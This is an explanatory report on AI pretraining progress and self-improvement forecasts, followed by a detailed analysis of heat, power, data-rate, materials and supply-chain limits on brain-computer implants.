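OpenAI's figures for 2026 show that models can improve much faster than hardware grows. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reported the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Additions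 to the world's compute grew at roughly the same rate throughout 2024–26, so the supply of new chips cannot explain the change by itself.

A sudden catch-up by OpenAI might explain the jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, using compute it already had. In that case, the jump was partly a delayed effect of earlier hardware and will not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports part of this account, noting that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier.

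GPT-5.2 was nevertheless far more capable than GPT-4, because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's models improved substantially while pretraining did not, then improved again when pretraining caught up. A forecast based only on chips would have mistimed both improvements.

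### AI that speeds up its own development

If AI systems take over much of AI research, software could improve quickly even with little new hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test for whether this would happen:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, each improvement helps AI researchers find the next one sooner, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers' ability to find them, and the acceleration gradually stops.

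Hardware affects this test because some methods work much better in large training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company had tested the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. This correction, which Davidson considers small, lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, enough to reduce an estimated r of 1.2 to about 0.9. A hardware slowdown could therefore prevent a software explosion if r is only slightly above 1, but would make little difference if r is 2.

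Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a different limit, the time needed to develop each new AI system. The model's reproduction number R, similar to that of an epidemic, compares the research boost from an improvement with the rising difficulty of further progress. When R is above 1, improvements amplify each other, but they grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle, however fast the research is. With R at 1.5, an improvement grows at most 2.25-fold in a year if a cycle takes six months, and 1.5-fold if it takes twelve. More compute speeds up research in this model without changing R. A shortage of data centres limits how much capability companies can deploy, and would also lengthen the cycle if it delayed training runs. Burtsev's scenarios illustrate these mechanisms and do not forecast dates.

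The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both a slowdown from energy or data shortages and a dramatic acceleration from AI research as plausible before 2030. Which one happens depends partly on whether AI can also speed up the construction of its own hardware. Epoch AI suggests that AI could improve project designs and that robots could build faster, but calls both possibilities very speculative.

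AI can help soonest with work done on a computer, such as chip design, grid studies and permit applications, but these are rarely the slowest steps. If a site needs a one-year grid study and then waits three to four years for transformers, using AI to halve the study time brings power only six months sooner. Shortening the wait for transformers requires more factories, and using robots to build them would first require factories to make the robots. AI could shorten lead times considerably in the 2030s, but most of the chip factories and power plants that will supply AI in 2029 have to be under construction by 2027.

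## Heat, power and data rate in brain implants

Supplying an implant with electricity is easier than getting rid of its heat. Nearly all the power an implant uses warms the tissue around it. Bossetti (2009), in *Design and Evaluation of a Transcutaneous Energy Transfer System*, describes coils that delivered 2 W through the skin of sheep to a 96-channel recording system. But the implanted parts warmed by up to about 5.5 °C, more than twice what the standard for implants allows.

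### How blood cools an implant

Heat spreads from an implant into nearby tissue, and blood carries most of it away. *Heat From an Implanted Power Source Is Mainly Dissipated by Blood Perfusion* (1997) showed that heated tissue became hotter when its blood flow was stopped.

The brain has an unusually good blood supply. Herrera Morales (2018), in *Bioheat Dissipation of an Implantable Brain-Computer Interface*, lists the blood flow and thermal properties of each tissue in the head. These values imply that blood removes about 38 mW of heat from each cubic centimetre of brain that is 1 °C warmer than the blood, compared with about 3 mW for resting muscle and 0.2 mW for skull bone.

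A simple formula shows how much heat a wide, flat implant can release into the brain. If k is the tissue's thermal conductivity and b is the heat that blood removes per unit of volume and per degree, then in a steady state

heat flow per unit area = temperature rise × √(k × b)

With k at 0.503 W per metre per °C and b at 37,900 W per cubic metre per °C, a rise of 1 °C corresponds to a heat flux of 138 W/m², or about 14 mW/cm². Small chips can release somewhat more heat per unit area for the same rise because heat also spreads sideways from their edges.

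### Temperature limits

Under ISO 14708-1, the international standard for powered implants, no outer surface may be more than 2 °C above the normal body temperature of 37 °C. The limit still applies if any single component fails, so a device that warms by 2 °C in normal use has no safety margin.

A manufacturer can instead limit the thermal dose, according to the *ITRUSST consensus on biophysical safety for transcranial ultrasound stimulation*. The thermal dose is an exposure's equivalent in minutes at 43 °C, and the limit for brain tissue is 2 minutes. In the usual formula, each degree below 43 °C makes a minute count a quarter as much, so a minute at 39 °C counts as 1/256 of a minute. Tissue at that temperature would reach the limit in about 8.5 hours. The thermal dose is useful for short periods of heating, such as battery charging, but not for an implant that runs all day.

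Many designers aim for a rise of only 1 °C because there is little evidence about heating that lasts for years. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* describes a rise of 2 °C as tolerable "over a timescale of hours", and notes that rats' brains may warm this much naturally when they are active. An implant may have to work for more than ten years, and Eichler and colleagues call for more research on prolonged mild heating.

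### Where the 40 mW/cm² figure comes from

Engineers usually convert the temperature limit into a maximum power per unit of surface area, most often 40 mW/cm². Papers on implants tend to cite Wolf's *Thermal considerations for the design of an implanted cortical brain-machine interface (BMI)* (2007) for this number. Bossetti, whose thesis Wolf supervised, describes the experiments that probably produced it. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University implanted heaters in dozens of cattle and measured the temperature of the surrounding tissue for weeks or months.

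The table compares their results for muscle with other estimates.

| Basis | Tissue | Heat flow | Temperature rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle experiments | Muscle | 40 mW/cm² | 2–3 °C |
| Cattle experiments | Muscle | 60–80 mW/cm² | 4–7 °C |
| Flat-surface formula | Brain | 28 mW/cm² | 2 °C |
| Herrera Morales's computer model | Under the scalp | 12–16 mW/cm² | 2 °C |
| 70 mW ceiling from Sen and colleagues, for a 3 cm³ implant | Brain | At most 7 mW/cm² | 1 °C |

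The last row follows from geometry, since a 3 cm³ object has a surface of at least 10 cm².

The cattle results only loosely support 40 mW/cm². The tissue often warmed by more than 2 °C. The 1997 study also found that muscle adapts to heat by increasing its blood flow, but it did not find this adaptation in lung tissue, which already has a high blood flow. The brain's resting blood flow is also high, so it may not adapt as muscle did.

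For a small chip on the surface of the brain, 40 mW/cm² is probably near the upper end of what is safe. For a larger implant under the scalp, it looks two to three times too high. Some authors use higher values. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a 2026 review, gives 80 mW/cm², although in the cattle experiments some muscle died at the highest temperatures produced by 60–80 mW/cm².

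### Power per channel

A device with 4 cm² of surface in contact with tissue could use

4 cm² × 40 mW/cm² = 160 mW

With 1,024 channels, that leaves 156 µW for each. The table shows how quickly the allowance shrinks with more channels or a stricter limit.

| Limit | Whole device | Per channel, 1,024 channels | 10,000 channels | 100,000 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mW/cm² | 160 mW | 156 µW | 16 µW | 1.6 µW |
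| 14 mW/cm² (2 °C under the scalp) | 56 mW | 55 µW | 5.6 µW | 0.56 µW |
| 7 mW/cm² (1 °C under the scalp) | 28 mW | 27 µW | 2.8 µW | 0.28 µW |

Each channel's share of the power has to cover its amplifier, the conversion to digital form, any processing and the radio. Bossetti's 2 W system used about 21,000 µW per channel. Eichler and colleagues' data work out at 38 µW per channel for BISC and 7.6 µW for Neuralink's chip. Power per channel has fallen by a factor of hundreds or thousands since 2009, although the newer figures cover only the chip.

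At 1,024 channels, both chips fit within the 40 mW/cm² limit. At 100,000 channels on a 4 cm² device, even Neuralink's chip would use nearly five times the power allowed. Amplifier power is hard to reduce much because lower-power amplifiers are noisier and miss small signals. Halving an amplifier's noise takes roughly four times the power.

Spreading the heat over a larger surface also helps. HALO, a research chip that processes brain signals, releases 15 mW from 1 mm², or 1,500 mW/cm², which would burn the tissue next to it. If a metal case spread the same heat evenly over 0.4 cm², HALO would meet the 40 mW/cm² limit. However, the surgeon has to make room for a larger case.

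### How much data the channels produce

Neurons communicate through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. To capture their shape, an implant has to measure each channel thousands of times a second. With 20,000 samples a second and 10 bits per sample, 1,024 channels produce

1,024 × 20,000 × 10 = about 205 million bits per second (205 Mb/s)

At the same settings, 100,000 channels would produce 20 billion bits per second.

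The radio's power is the data rate multiplied by the energy needed to send each bit. Engineers measure this energy in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Sen and colleagues put conventional Bluetooth, which Neuralink's N1 uses, at about 10,000 pJ per bit. Sending all the data would then take

205 million bits per second × 10,000 pJ = about 2 W

That is 13 times the whole 160 mW budget. Sen and colleagues allow the radio about 10 mW, enough for Bluetooth to send only 1 Mb/s.

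Ultra-wideband radios use far less energy per bit because they send very short pulses across a wide range of frequencies. BISC's radio sends 108 Mb/s at 39 pJ per bit, which takes about 4 mW. Laboratory ultra-wideband links have reached 1,660 Mb/s through 15 mm of tissue at 5.8 pJ per bit, or just under 10 mW. But many of the fastest links get about one bit in a thousand wrong. Raw spike recordings can tolerate at most one error in 10,000 bits, and compressed data about one in a billion. Error correction can close some of this gap by sending 10–15% more data.

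### Sending less data

An implant can also process the signals and send only part of the information. The table gives rough data rates for 1,024 channels. It assumes 20 spikes per second on each channel and 20 bits to record where and when each spike occurred. The decoder sends 40 values 100 times a second.

| What the implant sends | Data rate | Bluetooth power | Power at 39 pJ per bit | What is lost |
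|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 205 Mb/s | 2,050 mW | 8 mW | Nothing |
| Lossless compression, 10-fold | 20 Mb/s | 205 mW | 0.8 mW | Nothing, but errors do more damage |
| Signals below 500 Hz | 10 Mb/s | 102 mW | 0.4 mW | Spikes from individual neurons |
| Times of spikes | 0.4 Mb/s | 4 mW | 0.02 mW | Spike shapes and slower rhythms |
| Decoded output | 0.04 Mb/s | 0.4 mW | 0.002 mW | Everything the decoder does not use |

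With Bluetooth, only spike times and decoded output fit within 10 mW. With a radio like BISC's, an implant can send all the data from 1,024 channels, so there is little reason to discard any at that scale. At 100,000 channels, BISC's radio would need about 780 mW to send the raw data, so the implant would again have to reduce the data before sending it.

Neuralink held a public challenge to compress its recordings 200-fold without losing any information, which would leave an average of 0.05 bits for each 10-bit sample. Lossless compression cannot achieve this because part of every sample is random electrical noise, which no method can compress. Sen and colleagues cite an analysis that puts the limit below 10-fold.

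Neuralink therefore has to discard information. Spike times are enough for many movement decoders, but researchers lose the spike shapes that help identify types of neurons and the fast ripples that accompany some brain activity. They also cannot test later, better decoders on the full recording.

*Comparative analysis of energy transfer mechanisms for neural implants* describes research in which using only a subset of brain waves greatly reduced power consumption and improved accuracy.

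### Batteries, coils and ultrasound

| Source | Power available | Depth | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechargeable battery, 200 mAh | 35 mW for about 21 hours | Any, if the charging coil is near the skin | At least 1,000 charges, or about three years of daily charging |
| Inductive coil | Milliwatts to about 2 W | Best within 5 mm, up to 20 mm with large coils | No battery to wear out, but the patient must wear the outer coil |
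| Ultrasound | Usually under 1 mW for a millimetre-sized implant | 50 mm or more in soft tissue | No battery, but needs a transmitter in contact with the body |

The power figure for ultrasound is a rough norm. The number of charges comes from Bossetti, and newer batteries may last longer. Ordinary non-rechargeable batteries run out too soon for continuous recording. At 35 mW, a 10 ml battery with the best energy density Bossetti found would last less than two weeks.

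A rechargeable battery frees the patient from wearing a coil all day, but charging it can produce more heat than running the implant. Herrera Morales describes a wireless BCI with a 200 mAh battery in a titanium case. Charging it in an hour takes 0.6 W, but only 30% of the transmitted power reaches the battery, so up to 1.4 W heats the case. This heat would warm the case's surface by about 3 °C, based on its dimensions and the computer model. Charging over two hours would halve the heat and bring the rise under the 2 °C limit.

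Inductive coils have the longest record of powering implants wirelessly. Cochlear implants, which restore hearing, have used them for more than three decades, and manufacturers have shipped over 100,000. Coils are much less efficient in small, deep implants. Sen and colleagues report that efficiency falls below 0.1% when the implanted coil is under 3 mm wide and more than 15 mm deep. Delivering 10 mW would then take over 10 W outside the head, and tissue would absorb some of the lost power.

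Ultrasound suits tiny implants because its wavelength is short. At 1.85 MHz, its wavelength in tissue is about 0.8 mm, compared with about 11 mm for a 4 GHz radio wave in the brain, so a device about 0.8 mm in size can capture ultrasound efficiently. The skull is the main obstacle because it blocks at least 97% of the ultrasound's power. *Neural Dust* (2013) proposed placing a transmitter under the skull to power many tiny sensors scattered through the brain. The surgeon would have to implant the transmitter as well as the sensors.

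Magnetoelectric implants contain a material that converts a slowly varying magnetic field into electricity. The field passes through bone with little loss, but the external transmitter is usually large. In 2026, Motif Neurotech received US permission to test a brain stimulator of this type in patients.

### How leading devices handle the heat

| Device | Electrodes | Location | How data leaves the head | Chip power |
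|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | In the cortex | Bluetooth, a few hundred kb/s after compression | About 8 mW |
| Paradromics Connexus | 421 | In the cortex | Wires, with a radio planned | Not given |
| Precision Layer 7-T | 1,024 per array, up to 4,096 | On the cortex | Wires to a receiver outside the skull | Not given |
| Synchron Switch | 16 | In a blood vessel | Wire to a transmitter in the chest | Not given |
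| BISC | 65,536, with 1,024 active at a time | On the cortex | Ultra-wideband radio, 108 Mb/s | About 39 mW |

The electrode counts come from Sen and colleagues, and the power estimates are based on Eichler and colleagues' data. Neither source gives the power of the other three devices. The two power figures are not directly comparable because BISC transmits far more data. Its radio uses about a ninth of its power, so most of the heat comes from recording and processing the signals.

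Precision and Synchron avoid much of the problem by moving electronics away from the brain. A transmitter in the chest can be larger and release more heat, as with the pulse generators already used for deep brain stimulation. But the wiring can break or pull on the tissue, and a cable that passes through the skin can let in infection. Each channel may also need its own wire unless a chip near the electrodes combines the signals.

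### Growth in the number of neurons recorded

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every seven years, according to Eichler and colleagues. The number of channels in human implants has doubled about every six years. The first BrainGate patient received a 96-channel implant in 2004, and Neuralink implanted its 1,024-channel device in a person in 2024. Channel counts do not equal neuron counts, however, because one electrode may pick up several neurons or none.

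If channel counts keep doubling every seven years, going from 1,024 channels to 100,000 would take about 46 years. Sen and colleagues cite a projection that data rates will reach around 10 billion bits per second within a decade, for example with 20,000 channels. Going from 1,024 channels to 20,000 in ten years would require a doubling every 2.3 years, about three times as fast as the historical trend.

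A few hundred clearly recorded neurons have been enough for people with paralysis to type, produce speech through a computer and control a robotic arm. The heat limit is therefore a greater obstacle to recording whole brain regions in detail than to the first medical products.

### How far one implant can scale

Eichler and colleagues modelled the growth of eight existing wireless designs beyond 1,024 channels, using the 40 mW/cm² heat limit. If each new channel adds its own electronics and chip area, the power density stays constant, but the implant grows with the channel count. BISC covers 1.44 cm² with 1,024 active channels, so 100,000 channels would take about 140 cm². If the radio stays the same size and sends more data, the chip stays smaller, but every design eventually exceeds the limit.

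A radio can send more data over the same range of frequencies by encoding several bits in each symbol, but each extra bit takes much more power. Existing medical transmitters achieve about 15% of the ideal efficiency for this method. At 20%, the designs could support about twice as many channels on average, and a perfect transmitter would support about four times as many.

Decoding brain signals on the implant reduces the data the radio must send but adds computing. Eichler and colleagues tested two neural networks that turn brain signals into speech. At 1,024 channels, the simpler network could run on five of the eight designs, including BISC. The more complex network could run only on BISC and a related optical chip. Neither could run on Neuralink's chip. On the designs that could run them, the simpler network reached the heat limit at about 1,800 channels on average, and the more complex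 one at about 1,400.

Networks reach the limit quickly because the model increases both the size and the number of their layers in proportion to the number of channels. Doubling the channels therefore at least quadruples the arithmetic, while the power budget at most doubles. The table shows the largest version of the simpler network that would fit, as a share of its full size. In the last column, a wearable computer runs the later layers, and the implant has a more advanced 12-nanometre processor.

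| Channels | After dropping less useful channels | With both improvements as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 32% | 72% |
| 4,096 | 6% | 37% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 6% |

These results are probably too pessimistic about decoding. The model requires the network to finish before the next sample arrives, which allows only half a millisecond at the 2,000 samples a second for which the speech networks were designed. Sen and colleagues say a delay feels natural to users if it is under 50 milliseconds, and ideally under 10. A decoder that updates every 10 milliseconds would have 20 times as long to finish, so it could use far fewer arithmetic units. But the model counts only the power used for arithmetic, and its heat limit may be too high.

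The model may also overestimate the power that radios need. Ten thousand channels, each sampled 4,000 times a second at 12 bits per sample, produce 480 Mb/s. The laboratory link that uses 5.8 pJ per bit could send this with about 3 mW, if it worked as well in patients.

The recording electronics would then be the harder limit. Neuralink's chip uses 7.6 µW per channel. At that rate, 10,000 channels would use 76 mW, more than Sen and colleagues' 70 mW ceiling for a whole implant. Newer process nodes make digital processors more efficient but do little for the analogue circuits that amplify and transmit the signals.

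One way around this is to have many electrodes but record from only some of them at a time. BISC does this, so researchers can look for the most useful signals after surgery without powering every electrode at once.

Another approach is to use several implants. *A Multi-Site Accelerator-Rich Processing Fabric for Scalable Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2023) describes Hull, a design in which implants at different sites process signals locally and exchange data by radio. The paper reports a total data rate 100 to 1,000 times that of earlier systems within safe power limits. If the implants are far enough apart not to warm the same tissue, each has its own heat budget. Ten 1,024-channel devices could then record from about 10,000 channels, though a surgeon would have to place all ten.

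## Materials and components for implants

An implant that stays cool can still fail if body fluid reaches its circuits or scar tissue surrounds its electrodes. Several known materials last for years in the body, and the world produces far more of them than implants need. It is harder to find companies willing to supply small amounts of these materials, and of implant components, for use in patients.

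### What each material has to do

The fluid around the brain is warm salt water, which conducts electricity and corrodes many metals. The brain also moves slightly with every heartbeat, so a wire attached to it bends more than 30 million times a year.

| Part | Usual materials | Purpose | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Platinum, iridium oxide, conducting polymer | Pass signals between wire and tissue | Corrosion, cracking, scarring |
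| Insulation | Polyimide, parylene, silicone | Keep fluid off the wires while bending with the tissue | Peeling, cracking |
| Sealed case | Titanium, ceramic, glass | Keep moisture away from chips and batteries | Leaks at welds and seals |

Electrons carry current in a metal, but charged atoms and molecules carry it in tissue. An electrode that stimulates neurons has to pass charge from one to the other without dissolving or splitting water into gases. Platinum can safely deliver roughly 0.05–0.15 millicoulombs per cm² in each pulse, iridium oxide 1–5, and the conducting polymer PEDOT up to about 15. Suppose an electrode 50 micrometres across delivers 20 microamps for 200 microseconds:

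charge = 20 µA × 200 µs = 4 nanocoulombs

charge per unit area = 4 nC ÷ 0.00002 cm² = 0.2 millicoulombs per cm²

That is too much for platinum but well within the range of iridium oxide. PEDOT can deliver even more, but it is more likely to crack or peel off. Electrodes that only record do not have to deliver charge, but the same coatings reduce their electrical noise.

Polyimide is strong even in very thin films, and Neuralink uses it for its threads. Manufacturers deposit parylene as a vapour, so it can cover the needles of an electrode array evenly. Silicone is softer and has protected the leads of pacemakers and cochlear implants for decades. All three polymers let some water vapour through. This does little harm while the polymer sticks tightly to the metal, but if the layers separate, water collects in the gap and lets current leak between wires.

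Chips and batteries need better protection, usually a laser-welded titanium case. Wires leave the case through ceramic seals called feedthroughs. Because titanium blocks radio signals, the antenna sits outside the case or behind a ceramic or glass window.

A small case needs a much tighter seal than a large one. If V is the empty space inside and L is the leak rate for water vapour at a pressure difference of one atmosphere, the time before moisture reaches a level q is

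time = (V ÷ L) × ln[p ÷ (p − q)]

where p is the pressure of water vapour in the body, about 0.062 atmospheres. Electronics makers usually allow 0.005 atmospheres inside a sealed package. With a leak of one billionth of a cm³ per second, a case with 1 cm³ of empty space reaches this limit after 2.7 years. A case with 0.01 cm³ reaches it in ten days. A chip as thin as BISC has no room for a case at all, so it depends on coatings that leave no gaps.

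### How long implants last

Engineers estimate the life of a coating by soaking it in hot salt water. By a common rule, each 10 °C above body temperature doubles the speed of ageing:

speed-up = 2^((T − 37) ÷ 10)

Soak tests at 67 °C age implants eight times as fast as at body temperature (37 °C), so a ten-year test takes 15 months. University of Utah engineers used this method on wireless electrode arrays. Parylene alone protected the arrays for the equivalent of about 100 days. With a thin layer of aluminium oxide under the parylene, they were still working after the equivalent of 1,044 days. Soak tests can overestimate an implant's lifetime because a beaker doesn't pull on the wires or contain immune cells, which release corrosive chemicals such as hydrogen peroxide. They can also underestimate it if heat causes damage that wouldn't happen at 37 °C.

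Animal studies show many other ways that implants can fail. Researchers at Brown University studied 78 silicon arrays in 27 monkeys and found that 56% of the failures happened within a year. Sudden mechanical faults caused 48% of the failures, and most of these involved the connector that passed through the skin. Biological causes accounted for another 24%, most commonly tissue that grew under the array and pushed it out of the brain. Fully implanted devices don't need a connector through the skin, but tissue can still grow under their arrays.

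The immune system also surrounds electrodes with scar tissue, partly because silicon is tens of millions of times stiffer than the brain. An electrode can pick out spikes only from neurons within about 0.1 mm, so even a thin scar weakens the signal. Flexible threads should cause less scarring, but in Neuralink's first patient, about 85% of them pulled out of the brain within weeks. The company recovered much of the lost performance by changing its software.

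In people, the longest records come from older designs:

- The BrainGate trials followed 14 people with silicon arrays for a total of 12,203 days. They recorded 68 device-related problems, six of them serious. None was a brain infection or required surgeons to remove the implant.
- Five people in Pittsburgh and Chicago received electrodes that stimulate the sense of touch. On average more than half of the electrodes still worked reliably, including in one person after ten years.
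- A woman with ALS in the Netherlands used electrodes on the surface of her brain to communicate at home for seven years, until the signals faded as her disease progressed.
- Makers of cochlear implants report that 98–99% of their leading models still work after ten years.

The cochlear figures show that titanium, platinum and silicone can last in a device with about 20 electrodes. No one has comparable evidence for thin films with thousands of electrodes, because the first patients have not had them long enough.

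### Is there enough platinum and iridium?

Platinum is soft, so manufacturers often add 10% iridium to make it harder. If each implant contains 0.1 g of this alloy, a million implants need

1,000,000 × 0.1 g × 10% = 10 kg of iridium

and 90 kg of platinum. Iridium oxide coatings add almost nothing. A coating half a micrometre thick on 1,024 of the electrodes in the earlier example weighs about 12 millionths of a gram, or 12 g for a million implants.

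Iridium is one of the rarest metals that industry uses. Mining companies obtain it as a by-product of platinum and palladium, and it makes up only 2% of the platinum-group metals they produce, according to the industry association IPA (2026). South Africa supplies over 80% of it. A companion factsheet from IPA (2026) puts palladium mine output at about 197 tonnes in 2025, and platinum and palladium together at 86% of the group's output by mass. With about 170 tonnes of platinum, this implies

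(197 + 170) ÷ 0.86 × 2% = about 8.5 tonnes of iridium

The 2% is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 11 tonnes, and a million implants would use 0.1–0.2% of a year's output. Even if South Africa stopped exporting, the other producers would supply well over 100 times the amount needed. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Platinum-Group Metals* (2026) reports that the US government listed 15 kg of iridium that it could sell from its stockpile in fiscal 2025. That would be enough for 1.5 million implants.

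Johnson Matthey (2026), which refines platinum and iridium, expects iridium demand to exceed supply in 2026 for the second year running, because data storage and clean energy need more of it. The consultancy Metals Focus forecasts average 2026 prices of $7,200 an ounce for iridium and $2,190 for platinum, according to Kitco News' *Platinum shines brightest in bullish 2026 PGM outlook*. At those prices, the metal in one implant would cost about $8.70. A tenfold rise in the price of iridium would add about $21, a negligible amount for a device that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

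### The polymer shortage of the 1990s

Small orders become a problem when they expose the supplier to lawsuits. In the 1980s, the American company Vitek sold jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. Many of the implants broke up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had the money to pay damages. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million. That is about $61,000 per lawsuit, as much as DuPont would have received for the Teflon in 1.2 million implants.

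Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. By 1995, Dow Corning had spent more than $800 million on legal and administrative costs and filed for bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

Suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market. James Benson of the Health Industry Manufacturers Association, which represented device makers, told a Senate committee that Dow Corning had stopped selling silicone for permanent implants in March 1993, and that DuPont had stopped selling Teflon, Dacron polyester and Delrin for them in January 1994 (Benson 1994, *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Regulation and Government Information*). He said Dow Chemical would supply polyurethane for pacemaker leads only until April 1995. Fear of lawsuits after Vitek's collapse may not explain all of these withdrawals, since Dow Chemical had told customers about the 1995 date in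 1989, according to Medtech Insight.

DuPont had little to lose by leaving the implant market. Permanent implants used $600,000 worth of its three materials a year, less than 0.01% of a total market of $10.5 billion.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why a supplier would leave and not just charge more. Let p be the price and l the expected legal cost per unit, both as a fraction of the most that any implant maker would pay. The supplier's profit from implants is

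profit = (p − l) × (1 − p)

The first term is the profit on each unit, and the second is the share of implant makers that still buy at that price. The best price is halfway between l and 1.

| Expected legal cost | Best price | Implant makers that still buy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 1 or more | None | None | 0 |

Once the legal cost exceeds the most any customer would pay, no price makes the business worthwhile. DuPont was far past this point, having spent over $40 million on the legal defense of sales worth a few thousand dollars.

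Implant makers struggled to find replacements. One producer of artificial blood vessels approached more than 15 polyester makers and received samples at most, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical Implant Makers Warn of Cut Off in Supplies*. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers would not sell to implant makers, and many of the rest demanded proof that the buyer could cover their legal costs, which small companies often could not provide. Some manufacturers had stockpiled about three years' supply of DuPont's materials, but many had less. Two small suppliers began supplying silicone, and the industry worked with the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on tests to prove that the new material was equivalent.

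Benson warned that thousands of patients could lose access to vital devices. Stockpiles and new suppliers seem to have prevented the worst, and the damage to new products is better documented. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. They also fell more among American companies than among foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign polymers. This suggests that the supply of materials mattered, since a loss of public trust in implants would have hurt both groups. But the fall began in 1990, before DuPont and Dow Corning stopped selling, so implant makers' own fear of lawsuits may explain part of it.

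Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Under the Act, a supplier of materials or parts is generally liable for harm from an implant only if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it supplied did not meet the agreed specifications. It can ask a court to dismiss other claims early, before legal costs mount. The Act does not cover claims over silicone breast implants. The cost of defending a claim mattered more than the risk of losing. Clinton noted in his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) that no court had ever found these suppliers liable.

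Suppliers were slow to return after the Act. A year later, device makers had seen only a modest improvement, according to Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers*. Implant patents recovered four to five years after the Act, but Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration rather than a precise estimate of its effect. The Act also did not make small orders more profitable, and Congress doubted that such a small market could pay for new suppliers.

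### Chips, batteries and the cost of changing a part

Implant makers also need too few chips to be important customers for chip manufacturers. A 200 mm wafer holds about 180 chips the size of BISC (144 mm²). If 80% work, a usual production batch of 25 wafers yields about 3,600 working chips, probably more than all the BCIs surgeons have implanted so far. Designers can share a wafer with other customers to make prototypes, but for regular production they have to buy whole batches.

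Even a successful implant company would not be an important customer for a chipmaker such as TSMC. A million such chips would take about 6,900 wafers. At roughly $1,500 each, the wafers would cost $10 million, or about 0.01% of TSMC's 2025 sales. Permanent implants accounted for a similar share of DuPont's materials.

Old production lines also close. In 2025, TSMC said it would stop making chips on 150 mm wafers within two years and consolidate its 200 mm production. When the line that makes an implant's chip closes, the implant maker has to redesign the chip or buy enough for the rest of the product's life. Buying enough requires forecasting sales many years ahead. A company that sells 5,000 implants a year needs 50,000 chips for ten years if sales stay level, but 130,000 if they grow by 20% a year.

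Few companies make batteries for implants. Medtronic makes its own, while Integer and EaglePicher are among the few that sell to other companies. Implant makers can't simply use phone batteries, because a battery fault inside the body can require surgery or kill the patient. In 2016, after two deaths, St. Jude Medical recalled nearly 400,000 implanted defibrillators whose batteries could run down suddenly.

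Changing a supplier can introduce faults even when the part looks the same. The cochlear implant maker Advanced Bionics began buying feedthroughs from a second supplier, and some of them let moisture into the case. Advanced Bionics recalled the devices in 2006. The FDA said the company should have asked for approval before adding the supplier, and the company agreed to pay a $1.1 million penalty.

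To requalify a part, the manufacturer has to repeat ageing and safety tests, update its records and often wait for the regulator. The cost varies widely, but most of it does not depend on how many devices the company sells. A change that costs $2 million works out to $20 per implant for a company that will sell 100,000, and $2,000 per implant for one that will sell 1,000. A small company may therefore stay with a single supplier even though it knows the risk.

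### Did the memory shortage delay medical devices?

AI data centres' demand for memory has turned this old weakness into a current problem. Excluding protective equipment and disposable supplies, 75–80% of medical devices contain memory chips, according to the American trade association AdvaMed (2026), but the medical industry buys only 1–2% of the world's memory. *Semiconductor memory constraints are now a structural risk for medtech* (Lander and de Meel, 2026) points out that many devices use older types of memory, which manufacturers are phasing out. *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that chipmakers are moving capacity from two of these older types to more profitable products.

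In June 2026, nine trade groups, including AdvaMed and a second association of device makers, warned the US Treasury and Commerce Departments of risks to the production of cars and medical devices (NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage*, 2026). They asked the government to ensure that memory makers supplied all parts of the market and to speed up approval of regulated products that companies had to redesign. Faster approval would help device makers most directly, because they could start using a different chip sooner. In July, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), from the chip industry's association, SEMI, called for measures to expand American memory production.

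In a survey AdvaMed published in August, 75% of respondents reported problems with memory supply, 88% had seen higher prices, 63% faced limits on how much they could buy, and 56% were very concerned about supply. AdvaMed did not say how many companies answered. The sample may have been very small, since 12, 14, 10 and 9 companies out of 16 would give these percentages after rounding.

No one has publicly confirmed that the memory shortage has delayed production of a particular medical device. AdvaMed reports that some components take months longer to arrive, but says only that shortages "can delay production" and names no product. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chip shortage threatens medical device supply*, a TechInsights analyst predicted that some MRI machines might not get made.

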